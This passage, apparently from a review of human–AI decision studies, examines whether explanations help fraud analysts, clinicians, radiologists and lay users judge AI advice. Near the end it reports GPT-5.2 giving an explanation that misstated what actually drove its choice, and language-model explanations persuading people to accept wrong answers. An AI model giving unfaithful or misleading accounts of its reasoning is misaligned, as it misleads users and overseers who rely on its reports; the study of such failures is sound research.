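| TreeSHAP added | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48.1 |
| TreeInterpreter added | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 48.8 |
| LIME added | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42.1 |
| Random features added | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49.1 |
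| Irrelevant features added | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 52.6 |

This time the score made analysts more accurate, by about 6 points (p = .03), but it did not significantly reduce regret. Analysts caught about as many frauds as before and blocked fewer good sales, a less expensive mistake than missing a fraud. Approving every transaction would have been about 85% accurate, better than the analysts did in any condition, so accuracy is a poor measure of their work.

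None of the three explanation methods significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone, though average regret was slightly higher with all three. The researchers tried many other values for the costs in the regret formula, such as counting a missed fraud as anywhere from one to six times the purchase value, and found no significant difference in regret at any of those values.

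The purchases that analysts reviewed with LIME were probably harder, which may explain the poor 11.6% result. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data and calculated the regret the fraud model would have had alone on the same purchases. It was 16.4% for those shown with LIME, compared with 10.9% for TreeSHAP and 10.2% for TreeInterpreter. Each condition used different purchases, and a few expensive ones can change regret considerably.

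The study also doesn't rule out a useful benefit from TreeSHAP. Martin and colleagues give 90% confidence intervals for regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. If the two groups of purchases are treated as independent, the effect of TreeSHAP on regret could be anything from a reduction of about 2.4 percentage points to an increase of about 3.4. A 2.4-point reduction would cut the analysts' regret by roughly a quarter, which a retailer would want. The researchers calculated the study's statistical power for decision time but not for regret.

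Martin and colleagues also trained machine learning models to detect fraud from the same information the analysts saw. Adding explanations did not significantly help these models either, as one would expect if the explanations contained little extra information. All three methods calculate their scores from the purchase details and the fraud model, so they cannot give an analyst new information about the buyer. They can help only by showing how the model used those details or by directing attention to the right ones. However, the sample was again small, and a person might be able to use a signal that the models failed to find.

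The evidence for complementary performance is also weak. Analysts who saw the score and an explanation had slightly lower regret than the fraud model alone on the same purchases, but the confidence intervals overlapped. They had slightly higher regret than analysts who worked without the model, though those analysts reviewed a different set of purchases. The scoring also favored analysts over the model, because the researchers counted every escalated purchase as a correct decision.

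### Where the extra seconds came from

Explanations slowed the analysts down. Compared with the score alone, TreeSHAP added 16 seconds per purchase (p = .01) and TreeInterpreter added 14 (p = .03). LIME's 6-second difference was not significant. Retailers judge fraud analysts on speed as well as correctness, so Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the outcome worse.

These times include a penalty of 600 seconds for each escalated purchase, an estimate of how long the senior analyst would take. When analysts had only the purchase details, they escalated 5.9% of cases, which added 0.059 × 600 = 35 seconds to the average. With the score they escalated 2.2%, which added 13 seconds. The score saved 28 seconds per purchase, of which 22 came from escalating about 19 fewer purchases out of 500. If a senior analyst needed only two minutes per case, the score would save about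 10 seconds per purchase.

Without the penalty, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter each added about 10 seconds of reviewing time, so most of their slowdown came from analysts reading or checking. Follow-up interviews support this. One analyst read the explanations carefully and double-checked them, and another stopped using them when they made no sense, which was faster. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that at least some analysts checked details they would have skipped in live work, so the delay might be smaller in practice.

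Analysts took 11 seconds longer with TreeSHAP than with random features (p = .08), but the difference came from the penalty on about ten extra escalations. Without the penalty, they spent 48 seconds per purchase with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features. This weakens Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the random ones, which came near the end. Analysts also spent longer on purchases with placebos than on those with the score alone, so they do not seem to have ignored the placebos.

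### The same decisions at two fraud rates

The two studies changed several things at once, so comparing them cannot show which change mattered. It is possible to isolate the arithmetic effect of the fraud rate, however. Accuracy is the weighted average

accuracy = fraud rate × frauds caught + (1 − fraud rate) × good sales approved

The table keeps the analysts' rates of catching fraud and approving good sales from each study and changes only the fraud rate.

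| | 2021 study, half fraud | 2021 study, 15% fraud | Follow-up, half fraud | Follow-up, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 60% | 77% | 65% | 76% |
| Details and score | 53% | 72% | 69% | 82% |
| LIME added | 58% | 80% | 65% | 84% |
| TreeInterpreter added | 56% | 78% | 64% | 81% |
| TreeSHAP added | 60% | 79% | 64% | 82% |

A 2021 study concluded that analysts decided most accurately when they saw only the purchase details. If they had behaved the same way at the real fraud rate, they would have been slightly more accurate with any of the three explanations than with the details alone. This is because they blocked fewer good sales when they saw explanations, which matters more when most purchases are good.

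In the follow-up, analysts were about as accurate with explanations as with the score alone when 15% of transactions were fraudulent. If 50% had been fraudulent, the explanations would have looked harmful, with accuracy 3 to 5 points lower than with the score alone, because analysts who saw explanations caught fewer frauds. The difference in frauds caught was not significant in the study, which had only about 75 frauds per condition.

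The ranking also depends on the measure. At 15% fraud, the analysts' 2021 behaviour implies accuracy of 77% with the details alone and 80% with LIME. If all purchases had the same value, regret would be nearly equal, at about 11.6% and 11.7%.

The score lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in the follow-up at both fraud rates in the table, so the fraud rate does not explain the disagreement. It may be partly chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial sample could have confused analysts who expected much less fraud. Consistent with this, analysts in the 2021 study approved about 77% of purchases even though half were fraudulent. The arithmetic cannot capture such an effect because it assumes that people behave the same way at any fraud rate. The analysts had also practised with the score and all three methods before the follow-up.

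Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the 2021 study. That is a fair description of the results for the score, but both studies found that explanations had no significant effect on decisions compared with the score alone.

### Feeling surer without deciding better

After every decision in the follow-up, analysts rated their confidence and whether they had enough information. These ratings rose when analysts saw the score, and rose again when they saw explanations.

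| | Said they were sure of the decision | Rated the information 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 12% | 43% |
| Details and score | 24% | 54% |
| TreeSHAP added | 27% | 64% |
| TreeInterpreter added | 33% | 60% |
| LIME added | 36% | 68% |

Escalations are a check on these ratings, because analysts who really are more confident should pass fewer purchases to a senior colleague. The score more than halved escalations. Explanations did not reduce them further. The rate was slightly, but not significantly, higher with all three methods than with the score alone.

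In the follow-up, LIME received the highest ratings on both questions and was the fastest of the three methods. The same three people had given it the lowest ratings for speed in 2021. A designer who picked a method by its ratings would have rejected LIME after the 2021 study and chosen it after the follow-up, without good evidence in either case that it led to better or worse decisions.

The placebos test whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence. One kind listed six features picked at random from those the model used. The other listed features unrelated to fraud, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address or whether the price contained a 4, and randomly marked each as pointing towards or away from fraud.

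Analysts could tell something was wrong with the placebos. They felt less confident than with real explanations, and they rated the information as worse than the purchase details alone, even though the placebos came with those same details and the score. Yet their regret with the placebos, at 9.0% and 9.7%, was about the same as with the score alone or with TreeSHAP. They also escalated the fewest purchases with the placebos, so lower confidence did not make them more cautious.

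Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had already tested placebo explanations in a small study of a nutrition app (*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2019). The placebos raised users' ratings of their trust and understanding about as much as real explanations did. The fraud analysts were harder to fool, perhaps because they knew which details matter in their work.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found the opposite pattern with chess. About 100 online workers solved practice puzzles, and the program recommended a better move when they made a mistake. One group got no explanation, another got a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got an explanation that named the tactic, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

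In the chess study, workers who had learned the names of the tactics scored higher on the test than those who had read placebos (0.129 against 0.102, on a scale that rewards speed and few moves; p = .02). Workers without explanations scored 0.110, not significantly different from either group. All three groups reported similar satisfaction, and workers with placebos rated their explanations as highly as workers with real ones did, so the ratings did not show which explanation was better. The fraud analysts' ratings did distinguish the real explanations, but they were unrelated to how well the analysts decided.

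In Shymanski and colleagues' study, neither kind of explanation satisfied users more than no explanation, so the results don't support their claim that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied. Their result for test scores is also uncertain, because the analysis left out 163 of 371 attempts at test puzzles that were incomplete, slow or full of mistakes, and only 70 people remained.

The useful chess explanations taught a general idea that people could apply to the next puzzle, and the test measured whether they had learned it. The fraud explanations listed details of a single purchase that were already on the screen. This difference may matter more than whether the users were professionals.

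### Three analysts and a fixed order

Both fraud studies relied on the same three analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned purchases to conditions, and every analyst worked in every condition, which limited how much one slow or careless analyst could distort a comparison. The main results for speed and accuracy also held in a statistical model that accounted for differences between analysts. But three analysts are too few to show how fraud analysts in general respond to explanations, such as whether beginners benefit more than veterans.

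The order of the stages is a bigger problem. All analysts started with the purchase details, then saw the score and finally the explanations, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. Practice, boredom and growing familiarity with the interface could therefore look like effects of the score or the explanations. The analysts' confidence rose at each of the three stages, which might have happened with practice alone. It dropped when they reached the placebos, which shows that the content of the explanations also affected it. A better design would have varied the order of the conditions between analysts.

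The analysts received no feedback on their decisions during the follow-up, whereas in their usual work they regularly hear how they are doing and which cases they got wrong. Without that feedback, they had little chance to learn when an explanation was a good reason to override the score. In the interviews, they suggested that the system show similar feedback, such as how accurate an explanation had been for earlier purchases and how its reasons compared with the team's past decisions. They also wanted the important details on one screen so they could scroll less.

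The researchers worked out the costs for the regret formula after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts. The analysts had not been aiming for low regret as such; they said they had tried to be fast and precise, and that in real work a manager tells them what to prioritise, depending on the client and the time of year. Regret reflects the retailer's interests more closely than accuracy does, but it measures the analysts against a goal they had not been given.

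The findings also cover only one explanation format, a list of six features, and only purchases from autumn 2019 that were hard for a fairly ordinary model to classify. Analysts might benefit more from another format, or from explanations of the model's confident mistakes, which they rarely saw. Amarasinghe and colleagues would have preferred to randomly assign many analysts to different conditions, but they had already recruited every analyst available. A larger trial would need to recruit from a larger profession, such as hospital clinicians.

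## Hospital clinicians given biased diagnostic advice

The explanations shown to the fraud analysts contained no new information about the buyer. In a larger experiment with hospital clinicians, the explanations did add information by showing that the AI was basing its diagnosis on the wrong part of an X-ray. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately biased an AI model and found that explanations did not significantly help 457 clinicians catch its mistakes.

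The US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an announcement from the researchers' own university, the University of Michigan. This safeguard works only if clinicians can recognise bad reasoning.

### A model that made the same mistake repeatedly

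The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they each took an online survey with nine vignettes. Each vignette described a patient's symptoms, physical examination and laboratory results and included a chest X-ray. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. For each patient, clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

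According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, clinicians diagnosed the patients in the first two vignettes unaided as a baseline, the next six with an AI's estimates, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The estimates came from a standard model in three of the six AI vignettes and from a biased model in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the estimates and 231 to see the estimates alone.

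The researchers built three biases and showed each clinician only one. *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, lists them. One model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another did the same for pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and the third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Estimates for the other two diseases came from the standard model, so only three of the 18 estimates each clinician saw were biased.

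Real models can pick up such biases from their training data. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of a model trained on data in which doctors underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn that women are at lower risk and then repeatedly underdiagnose them too. In the food study, by contrast, the scripted mistakes had no common cause, so spotting one did not help people predict the next.

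### Heatmaps that highlighted bones instead of lungs

The explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-rays. In one patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap coloured part of the lung, while the age-biased model's heatmap coloured the collarbones, ribs and vertebrae. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Bone density is a reasonable clue to age, but it does not show whether someone has pneumonia.

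This was a favourable test for explanations because the clinicians knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, and the heatmap gave them information about the model that was not in the patient's notes. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was flawed and stop relying on it. The team's registered hypothesis was more modest, that heatmaps would help clinicians recover part of the accuracy they lost because of the biased advice.

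### A large loss that heatmaps barely reduced

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, from a radiology news site, gives the accuracy in each condition.

| Advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
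| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 fewer points when they saw heatmaps (the table's figures differ slightly because of rounding), but Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not significant. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of at least 3 points if the accuracy figures cover all three diagnoses per vignette, and at least 5 if they cover only the biased one. The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect, or they may have prevented around half of the loss. Heatmaps from the standard model raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which is also within the margin of error.

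Most of the loss came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This is expected, because all three biases pushed clinicians towards diagnosing diseases that patients might not have.

The figures also give an idea of how much bias would cancel out the benefit of the AI. If the advice is biased for a share q of patients, the average change in accuracy without heatmaps is

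(1 − q) × 2.9 − q × 11.3

The change in accuracy is zero when q is 2.9/14.2, or 20%, without heatmaps and 4.4/13.5, or 33%, with them. On a ward where a quarter of the patients are over 80, a model with the age bias would lower accuracy by 0.7 percentage points without heatmaps and raise it by 1.0 point with them. The heatmaps' advantage in this example depends on two differences that could be due to chance, but the loss of accuracy from the bias does not.

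Heatmaps also did not appear to increase overreliance. Unlike the lay people who judged beer reviews and LSAT questions, the clinicians did slightly better with explanations even when the advice was biased.

### Whether clinicians noticed the bias

Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes the study's conclusion that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". Accuracy is only indirect evidence of this, because correcting the age-biased model took several steps. Clinicians had to understand that the colours marked whatever had driven the estimate, see that the coloured bones had nothing to do with pneumonia, and decide to ignore the estimate. They then had to make the diagnosis themselves, which they got right 73% of the time at baseline. Failure at any of these steps would have led to a similar score.

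Many clinicians probably had trouble interpreting the heatmaps. Two-thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so an odd heatmap may not have worried them. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that text might describe the model's behaviour better than images.

Heatmaps may have been especially unsuitable for one of the biases. A heatmap can show that a model is using the bones in an X-ray, but it is harder to see how it could reveal that the model is responding to a filter on the image, because the filter isn't located in any part of the body.

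The clinicians also saw only three biased estimates, too few for them to notice a pattern such as high pneumonia estimates for every patient over 80. A doctor who used the model for months might notice the pattern, or might get so used to the heatmaps that they stopped looking at them.

### What a survey leaves out

The survey's participants had only the vignette, whereas clinicians on a ward can examine a patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. The participants may therefore have relied on the AI more than they would at work. But clinicians at work can also be under time pressure, and in an editorial published with the study, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues warn that this would probably worsen automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine over one's own judgement.

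The participants treated patients and had a median age of 34, younger than clinicians in general. Radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better because they read X-rays routinely. Participants saw the unaided vignettes first, so practice may account for some of the gain from the standard model. But practice does not explain why accuracy fell with the biased model, and it should have affected the groups with and without heatmaps equally.

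### Radiologists with GPT-4's reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) later tested written explanations on radiologists and found a benefit. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions, typing in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The advice came from GPT-4, a 2023 language model much weaker than current ones.

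The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to work alone or with AI advice in one of three formats. The plain format gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list format gave the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification, much as doctors are trained to think. The step-by-step format gave the reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (95% interval) | Radiologists who repeated a wrong diagnosis |
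|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The last column gives a range where the figure depended on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists with the step-by-step format were 7.2 points more accurate than those with the plain format (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = .04). When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage was 7.0 points and no longer significant at the 5% level (p = .08).

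Some of the advantage may have come from better diagnoses instead of better explanations. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a plain answer. One more right answer could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who copies it by up to 5 percentage points. The researchers tried to separate the two effects by adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and the step-by-step format still had an advantage (p = .016).

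They also separately analyzed the cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with plain advice, not a significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this check leaves out the cases where the advice mattered most. However, the formats gave different advice on the excluded cases, so results from those cases can't show what the reasoning contributed by itself.

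Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step format as with the plain one. The gain probably came more from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses. But GPT-4 made only four mistakes in the step-by-step format, so a small effect on error correction would be hard to see.

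The list format did worst even though it resembles ordinary medical practice. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists tended to adopt it, as lay people did when Xu and colleagues showed them GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers. The benefit of an explanation in this experiment therefore depended heavily on its format. The researchers call their study a proof of concept that needs confirmation outside vignettes.

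### Dermatologists looking twice at the same moles

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a smaller benefit. They asked 76 dermatologists to decide whether each of 16 skin images showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The dermatologists first saw the AI's diagnoses without explanations. They then saw the same images with explanations that named a feature dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked where it was.

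Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013), or about half an image per dermatologist. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was significant among the 51 who took part by webcam, but not among the 25 tested with a dedicated eye-tracking device (84.0% to 86.3%, p = .31).

Because doctors always saw the advice with explanations second, some of the gain could come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, so the first round should have had little influence on the second. But they acknowledge that even without remembering an image, people may improve with practice or pay more attention in one round than the other. A group that saw the plain advice twice would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

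Part of the gain could also come from dermatologists agreeing with the AI more often. In the readings used for the eye-tracking analysis, they disagreed with it on 109 of 753 images without explanations and on 95 with them. The AI that gave explanations was 86.5% accurate on the larger set the images came from, so agreeing with it more often would usually help. Dermatologists who used it scored below 86.5%, so there is no sign that they and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

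*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a test of 35 neurosurgeons that used a similar sequence. Their accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but this further increase was not significant.

### Clinicians' ratings of explanations

Clinicians tend to like AI explanations more than the effect on their decisions justifies. In an earlier study by Chanda's team, explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Chanda and colleagues now caution that ratings of confidence and trust can reflect a wish to give the expected answer.

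*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found the same gap when clinicians tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. One group saw the AI's predictions and their probabilities, and another also saw saliency maps and scores for regions of the face. Participants found the support useful, particularly when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses overall.

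*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians gave their highest ratings to a written report combined with a box drawn around the relevant part of the image. Yet across all explanation types in the survey, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

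Doctors can also underestimate how much they rely on AI. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of specialists who score sleep recordings, cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

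## Explanations written by language models

Most explanations people now see next to an AI's answer are paragraphs written by a language model, like the reasoning from GPT-4 that helped the radiologists. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such a paragraph is an argument that the answer is correct, not a description of how the model arrived at it. The text is also fluent whether or not the answer is right. To get explanations for wrong answers, Kim and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

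### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Ordinary forward simulation is a poor test of these explanations, because the text usually gives away the answer that people are supposed to predict. Researchers get around this by changing the question. Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone who has seen a model's answer to one question can predict its answer to an altered version. The value of the explanation is the gain in accuracy when the person can also read it:

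gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured how much GPT-4's explanations helped 28 student volunteers predict its answers. One question was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that pins need particular dimensions and weights, that Oscars serve a different purpose and that the game would damage them. The changed question was whether it would work if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of pins. The explanation did not rank its reasons, so a reader who thought weight was decisive should predict yes, while one who thought purpose was decisive should predict no.

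The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of 50 questions, first without the explanation and then with it. They had to choose yes or no even when unsure.

| How the question changed | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new premise meant to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| An added background fact | 76% | 82% |
| One term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
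| A word such as "all" changed to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| A new question from a language model (average of three models) | 53% | 53% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about 15 predictions out of 700, which chance could easily produce. The volunteers also saw each question again with its explanation, so some of the gain could come from thinking about the question a second time. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve prediction for both people and language models. That conclusion is too strong, because the gain was only two points and disappeared on the questions written by language models.

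The volunteers' written comments suggest that they did best when an explanation named a criterion that also determined the answer to the changed question, and made mistakes when it included a striking but irrelevant detail. For instance, one volunteer read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and assumed this determined what GPT-4 would answer about police officers.

### Language models as stand-ins for human readers

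Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask a second language model to make the predictions. Hong and Roth tested both people and language models. Averaged over the same seven kinds of changed question, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations appeared to help their stronger model judge, GPT-4.1, far more than they helped people.

| GPT-4.1 predicting GPT-4's answers | Without explanation | With explanation |
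|---|---|---|
| Made a prediction | 64% | 81% |
| Right when it made a prediction | 84% | 86% |
| Right overall, with no prediction counted as wrong | 54% | 70% |

The 16-point gain comes almost entirely from the first row. GPT-4.1 could decline to predict, which Hong and Roth counted as a mistake. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its accuracy would have been 72% without explanations and 79% with them, a gain of 7 points. The volunteers could not decline, so their two points should be compared with the 7, not the 16.

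The model judges also imitated the volunteers poorly. When a model judge and a person answered the same question, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time, whether or not they had seen the explanation.

The best evidence that these explanations contain real information about the model comes from a larger test without human participants. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In one task, a model decided from a short description whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a second patient whose description differed in one or two features. The cases came from existing datasets, so the changes were realistic.

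Explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model that wrote them. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, so its normalized gain is 33%. The 18 models had normalized gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models can explain something about their own decisions that an outsider could not work out from the answer.

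But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve into the four men.

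### Simulators that don't need the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues showed in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) that a model standing in for a human reader can score well while making little use of the explanation. They asked four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The explanations included highlighted words, lists of concepts and short reasons written by another language model.

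The researchers chose test cases so that each classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the true answer would score 50%. Simulators scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a task description and the names of the possible answers, without any explanation or earlier outputs from the classifier. To reach 70%, they had to match the classifier on at least 40% of its errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the cases that fool a classifier also tend to fool a language model.

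Adding explanations changed few predictions. Three of the four simulators improved slightly, and one did worse. On film reviews, the simulators gave the true answer almost every time, whatever other information they saw, so they were classifying the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Two sets of concepts for telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart had the same average score of 71%, although one described dentists with words such as "teeth" and the other with words such as "professor". The gains were clearest on a dataset of emotions, where the simulators could not easily find the true answer themselves.

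A high score may not reflect the quality of the explanation, because the simulator may be able to predict the answer from what it already knows. Participants in the food study's prediction task had a similar shortcut, since they knew the true fat content. Comparing accuracy with and without the explanation, as Hong and Roth did and as Mayne and colleagues did, removes this inflation. But if a simulator mostly relies on what it already knows, a small gain may mean either that the explanation was useless or that the simulator barely used it.

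Researchers often hide the names of the answers, replacing "surgeon" with "Class 0", so that the simulator can't just solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that listed the predicted class as its own reason. It beat every real method because it told the simulator that Class 0 meant surgeon, so the scoring rewarded it for revealing the hidden name.

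Poché and colleagues say their results do not prove that simulators ignore explanations. Their simulators were fairly small models, and the systems they explained were classifiers, not language models answering questions. A stronger simulator might use explanations better, but it would probably also be better at solving the task without them.

### Right and wrong answers from a chatbot

Kim and colleagues studied decisions directly by asking 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each question, participants saw an answer from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. ChatGPT generated the explanations using GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

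The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages. The final row assumes that people would respond the same way to a chatbot that was right more often.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Rated the justification, right answers (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
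| Rated the justification, wrong answers (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Correct overall, Theta right half the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Correct overall, if Theta were right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, which is what an explanation should do.

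The ratings did not reflect this difference. An explanation raised the rating of Theta's justification by nearly three points whether the answer was right or wrong, and the two averages were almost identical. For wrong answers, people rated explanations 1.6 points above sources, although they accepted 83% of those answers with explanations and 68% with sources. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, but only 28% did when it came with an explanation.

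The best design for decisions depends on how often the chatbot, Theta, is right. Showing sources alone works better than showing explanations alone when Theta is right less than about 75% of the time, and better than showing both when it is right less than about 57% of the time. Above about 57%, showing both works best, because people then lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

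Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, which explains why participants with no explanation or sources agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. People's first guesses on such questions tend to be wrong, so an explanation of the right answer can correct many of them. The benefit of explanations for right answers may be smaller on ordinary questions. The study also had no group that worked without Theta, so it can't show augmentation.

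The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be because those who clicked were more careful. The linked pages were mostly accurate, which made it possible to catch Theta's errors. Links that supported the wrong answer would presumably have done harm.

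Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said yes, but gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is just under half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83% of those that had consistent ones (p = .002). This suggests that some people read the explanations closely enough to notice an error, although the three questions may also have been easier to get right.

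### Fact-checking with the evidence on the same screen

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict of true or false, the model's certainty and two documents they could open to check the verdict. One group also read the model's reasons for its verdict, and another read its reasons for being more or less certain. The model was Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model from 2024, and half of its verdicts were wrong.

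| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Rated the explanation helpful (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Participants rated both kinds of explanation significantly more helpful than a plain restatement of the AI's verdict. Neither kind significantly changed how often they used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Participants with explanations read fewer of the documents without deciding noticeably better or worse, so the explanations may have saved them some reading.

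This experiment found no overreliance, unlike Kim and colleagues' experiment, possibly because almost all participants opened at least one of the documents. Kim and colleagues' participants had to follow a link to another website, and most never did.

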